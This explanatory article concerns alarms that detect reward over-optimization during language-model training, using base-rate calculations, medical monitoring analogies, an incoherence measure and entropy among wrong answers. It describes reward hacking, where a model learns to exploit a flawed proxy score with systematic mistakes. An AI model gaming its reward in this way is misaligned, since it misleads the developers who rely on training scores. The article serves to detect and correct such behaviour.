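To read the 80% sensitivity as an 80% chance that the alarm is right would be the prosecutor's fallacy. The correct calculation multiplies the odds of over-optimization by the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate. The first alarm multiplies the odds by 4 (80/20) and the second by 16 (80/5). The result depends heavily on how common over-optimization is:

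| Share of checkpoints over-optimized | Chance that the first alarm is right | Chance after both tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 39% |
| 5% | 17% | 77% |
| 20% | 50% | 94% |

All of these rates are hypothetical, since nobody has measured how often language models become over-optimized in ordinary development. The false-alarm rates of variability alarms are almost as uncertain. Wang's partly entropy-based alarm for the household-task agents gave at most one false alarm in 11 healthy runs, but with so few runs, the true rate could be as high as 41% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

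The second test helps this much only if its mistakes are independent of the first alarm's. Suppose its false-alarm rate is still 5% over all sound checkpoints, but every one of its 47.5 false alarms falls on a checkpoint that also set off the first alarm. When both go off, the chance that they are right is then only 40%. This could easily happen if the first alarm used embedding distance and the second used the Vendi Score, since both would react to the same harmless narrowing. A held-out reward model or a sample of human judgments would be a better second test.

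Requiring two tests to agree also means missing more cases. Together they catch 32 of the 50 over-optimized checkpoints, a sensitivity of 64%. If releasing a bad model would do serious damage, a developer may prefer to investigate every first alarm and accept that most will be false.

Testing many times during one run creates more false alarms. With a 20% false-alarm rate and 20 independent checks, a sound run has a 99% chance of setting off the alarm at least once. Even a 5% rate would produce a false alarm in 64% of sound runs. Neighboring checkpoints resemble each other, so the checks aren't independent and the figures would be lower in practice. A false-alarm rate is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports whether it applies to one check or to a whole run.

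When the alarm stays silent, the chance that a checkpoint is over-optimized falls from 5% to 1.3%. This is useful, but 10 of the 50 over-optimized checkpoints are among the 770 that don't set off the alarm, so developers should also check some of those 770 against a trusted measure of quality. If a diversity bonus keeps the alarm silent for 99% of both good and over-optimized checkpoints, a silent alarm leaves the chance at 5%.

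### Monitoring premature babies

Researchers have tested alarms based on heart rate variability in trials with thousands of patients. A premature baby's heartbeat may become less variable and occasionally slow down briefly hours or days before doctors diagnose sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

*Heart rate analysis in neonatal sepsis* explains that low variability alone is an unreliable sign because slowdowns in heart rate also add variation. The HeRO monitoring system therefore combines the standard deviation of the intervals between heartbeats with sample entropy and a measure that detects the slowdowns. It shows a baby's risk of sepsis over the next 24 hours as a multiple of the average risk.

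Moorman, Carlo and colleagues (2011), in *Mortality reduction by heart rate characteristic monitoring*, tested the system in nine American hospitals on 3,003 babies who weighed less than 1,500 grams at birth. The system scored every baby, but staff could see the scores for only a randomly chosen half.

| Outcome | Score hidden | Score shown |
|---|---|---|
| Days alive without a ventilator, out of 120 | 93.6 | 95.9 |
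| Deaths | 10.2% | 8.1% |
| Deaths within 30 days of a first confirmed sepsis | 16.1% | 10.0% |
| Blood tests for suspected sepsis, per month | 1.6 | 1.8 |
| Days on antibiotics | 15.0 | 15.7 |

The reduction in deaths amounts to one life saved for every 48 babies monitored. The same share of babies developed sepsis in both groups, but fewer of those with sepsis died when staff could see the score, which suggests they treated the infection earlier. The researchers could not test this directly because nobody knows exactly when an infection begins.

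The evidence is good but not conclusive. The trial's main outcome was the number of days alive without a ventilator, and the difference could plausibly be due to chance (P = 0.08). Deaths were one of four secondary outcomes, and that result only just met the usual threshold for statistical significance (P = 0.04). Two of the researchers owned shares in the company that makes the system.

The score can be useful despite many missed cases and false alarms. In routine use at one hospital, only 17 of 46 babies with bloodstream infections had a score of 2 or more in the two days before testing. Of the babies who ever scored 5 or more, only 9% had such an infection at any point in their stay.

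The mistakes may be tolerable partly because staff did not have to act on the score alone. According to *The principles of whole-hospital predictive analytics monitoring for clinical medicine*, the system in the trial displayed the changing risk with no audible alarm, fixed threshold or required treatment. Staff had learned that a rising score was a reason to examine the baby and consider a blood test. A false alarm therefore usually led only to an examination and perhaps a blood test.

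Other doctors have added a second test that does not depend on the heart. *Introducing heart rate variability monitoring combined with biomarker screening* (Kurul, van Ackeren and colleagues, 2022) describes a guideline that a hospital introduced in 2018, which combines heart rate variability with blood markers of inflammation. A held-out measure of quality could serve as the second test for an AI model.

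### Monitoring babies during labor

Fetal monitoring is a less encouraging example. During labor, a machine can record the baby's heart rate continuously, and doctors look for low variability and for slowdowns that come late after a contraction. Either can mean the baby is short of oxygen. If the recording looks bad enough, doctors may deliver by cesarean section.

*Uncertain value of electronic fetal monitoring in predicting cerebral palsy* (1996) examined the records of children born in four California counties. Low variability in the fetal heart rate was associated with 2.7 times the odds of cerebral palsy, and repeated late slowdowns with 3.9 times. But only 0.19% of normal-weight babies with either warning sign had cerebral palsy, so 99.8% of the warnings were false alarms for it.

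The paper calls this figure a false-positive rate, but it is the share of alarms that were false. A false-positive rate is usually the share of healthy babies who set off an alarm, which was much lower here. The reported numbers imply that about 11,000 babies, roughly a tenth of those monitored, had a warning sign. Nearly all the alarms were false because cerebral palsy is so rare. Monitoring also missed most cases, since the signs appeared in only 21 of the 78 monitored children who had cerebral palsy.

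Cochrane's *Continuous cardiotocography (CTG) as a form of electronic fetal monitoring (EFM)* combined trials that compared continuous monitoring with listening to the baby's heartbeat at intervals. A relative risk above 1 means the outcome was more common with continuous monitoring.

| Outcome | Relative risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Cesarean section | 1.63 | 1.29–2.07 |
| Birth with forceps or a vacuum cup | 1.15 | 1.01–1.33 |
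| Seizures in the newborn | 0.50 | 0.31–0.80 |
| Cerebral palsy | 1.75 | 0.84–3.63 |
| Death of the baby | 0.86 | 0.59–1.23 |

Continuous monitoring halved the number of seizures, which affected about one baby in 500. It also led to many more operations and had no clear effect on deaths or cerebral palsy. Most of the trials took place before 1994, and Cochrane rates the evidence on most outcomes as low quality. The other women's babies had their heartbeats checked too, so the comparison doesn't show that monitoring is useless.

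In some of the trials, doctors could check a worrying recording by testing a drop of the baby's blood. Access to this second test did not appear to change the outcomes, although in theory a second test should remove many false alarms. That reduction depends on the second test being accurate, independent of the first and quick enough to affect the decision. Developers would need to confirm that their own checks meet these conditions.

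A normal fetal heart recording is more informative than an abnormal one. *Intermittent Auscultation for Intrapartum Fetal Heart Rate Surveillance* reports that normal variability, together with a normal heart rate and occasional accelerations, is a very good sign that the baby has enough oxygen, while most abnormal patterns are poor evidence of trouble. Part of this difference comes from the base rate. In the example with 1,000 checkpoints, 98.7% of those that raise no alarm are sound, which is only slightly higher than the 95% of all checkpoints that are sound.

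Acting on an alarm also makes it harder to learn whether the alarm was right. *Long-term neurological health of the term offspring born via cesarean section* found that babies delivered by emergency cesarean after a worrying recording did not have more neurological illness later. The operations may have prevented harm, or the babies may never have been in danger. AI developers can avoid this problem by stopping the main run when an alarm goes off but continuing to train a copy to see whether quality falls.

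The two medical alarms differ in many ways, so comparing them can't isolate what makes an alarm useful. One obvious difference is the burden of responding to a false alarm, since an unnecessary cesarean is far worse than an unnecessary blood test. By the same reasoning, a variability alarm that prompts a few hundred quality checks could be worthwhile even if it is right only 17% of the time, but one that automatically ends a training run would need to be far more accurate.

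### Consistent and inconsistent errors

A drop in variability is more worrying when it affects a model's wrong answers. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, offer a useful way to think about this. They divide a model's error into bias, which is how far its average answer is from the right one, and variance, which is how much its answers differ from one another:

error = bias² + variance

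They define incoherence as the share of the error that comes from variance. Suppose the right answer is 100:

| Model's answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 or 110, equally often | 0 | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Always 110 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Always 102 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |

If the correct answer is 100, a model that always answers 110 has the same total error as one that alternates between 90 and 110, but its mistakes are systematic, as one would expect from a model that has learned to exploit a flawed score. A model that always answers 102 is just as consistent but does little harm, so low incoherence is a bad sign only if the error has not fallen too.

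Hägele and colleagues measured incoherence in several 2025 reasoning models on multiple-choice questions, programming and safety tests. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more inconsistent their errors became. Larger models were not reliably more or less consistent. The researchers conclude that random failures may be a larger part of the danger from advanced AI than many people expect. They are therefore relatively more concerned about reward hacking, which they count as a source of bias, than about a model that coherently pursues a goal nobody trained it to have.

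The study that measured incoherence did not test whether it falls before or during over-optimization, so using it as an alarm goes beyond what the study showed. Training often changes how long a model reasons, which could raise or lower incoherence by itself, so a fair comparison between two checkpoints would use answers of similar length. The method also requires tasks with a known right answer, so it can't directly measure a loss of variety in stories or advice.

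Measuring variety only among wrong answers can distinguish runs that overall diversity would rank the wrong way round. Suppose a model answers a question 100 times. At first it is right 60 times, and its 40 mistakes are spread evenly over eight different wrong answers. Two training runs then change it in different ways:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Entropy of all answers (nats) | Entropy of wrong answers (nats) |
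|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60 | 40, spread over eight | 1.50 | 2.08 |
| Sound run | 90 | 10, spread over eight | 0.53 | 2.08 |
| Flawed run | 60 | 40, all the same | 0.67 | 0 |

Overall entropy falls further in the sound run than in the flawed one. Entropy among the wrong answers stays the same in the sound run but drops to zero in the flawed one. Removing errors at random does not make the remaining ones more alike, so if they do become more alike, something is pushing the model toward a particular mistake.

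A model can repeat the same wrong answer even without a flawed reward. Karouzos and colleagues tested models on TruthfulQA, a set of trick questions based on popular misconceptions. For every model, the majority vote among 16 answers was less accurate than a single answer, because the models had settled on the misconceptions. This was true even of the base model, which had never trained against a reward, so its repeated errors presumably came from its training text. Repeated errors can also mean that a question is ambiguous or that the answer key is wrong.

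Developers can narrow down the cause by comparing the model with the version from the start of reinforcement learning, on questions that both get wrong, to see whether the errors became more alike during training. They can also look up the proxy reward of the most common wrong answer. A wrong answer that is spreading and earns a high score is direct evidence of a flaw in the reward. If the answer earns a low score, the cause is probably somewhere else.

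### What to check after an alarm

It makes sense to begin with quick checks that rule out the most common harmless causes and leave expensive human judgments until later. If a release is close, the developer should hold it and collect those judgments at once.

1. Save the checkpoint and, if possible, continue training a copy so that the outcome becomes known.
2. Sample the model again with the original settings, along with an unchanged older model. If both have become less varied, the measurement has changed.
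3. Compare the drop with sound runs that had reached the same training score.
4. Look at each type of task separately, and set aside questions with one right answer and any consistency that the developers planned in advance.
5. Where a program can check the answers, measure diversity separately among right and wrong ones. A loss among right answers means that the model is using fewer good solutions. Among wrong answers, it may mean that the model has learned a particular mistake.
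6. Read the answers or phrases that have become more common, and check whether the proxy reward favors them.
7. Score a new sample with people, a held-out reward model or another trusted measure, and compare the results with those from earlier checkpoints. If the proxy reward has risen and trusted quality has fallen by more than the sampling error, stop the run, go back to the best earlier checkpoint and fix the reward before training again. If quality is still rising, continue and test again soon.
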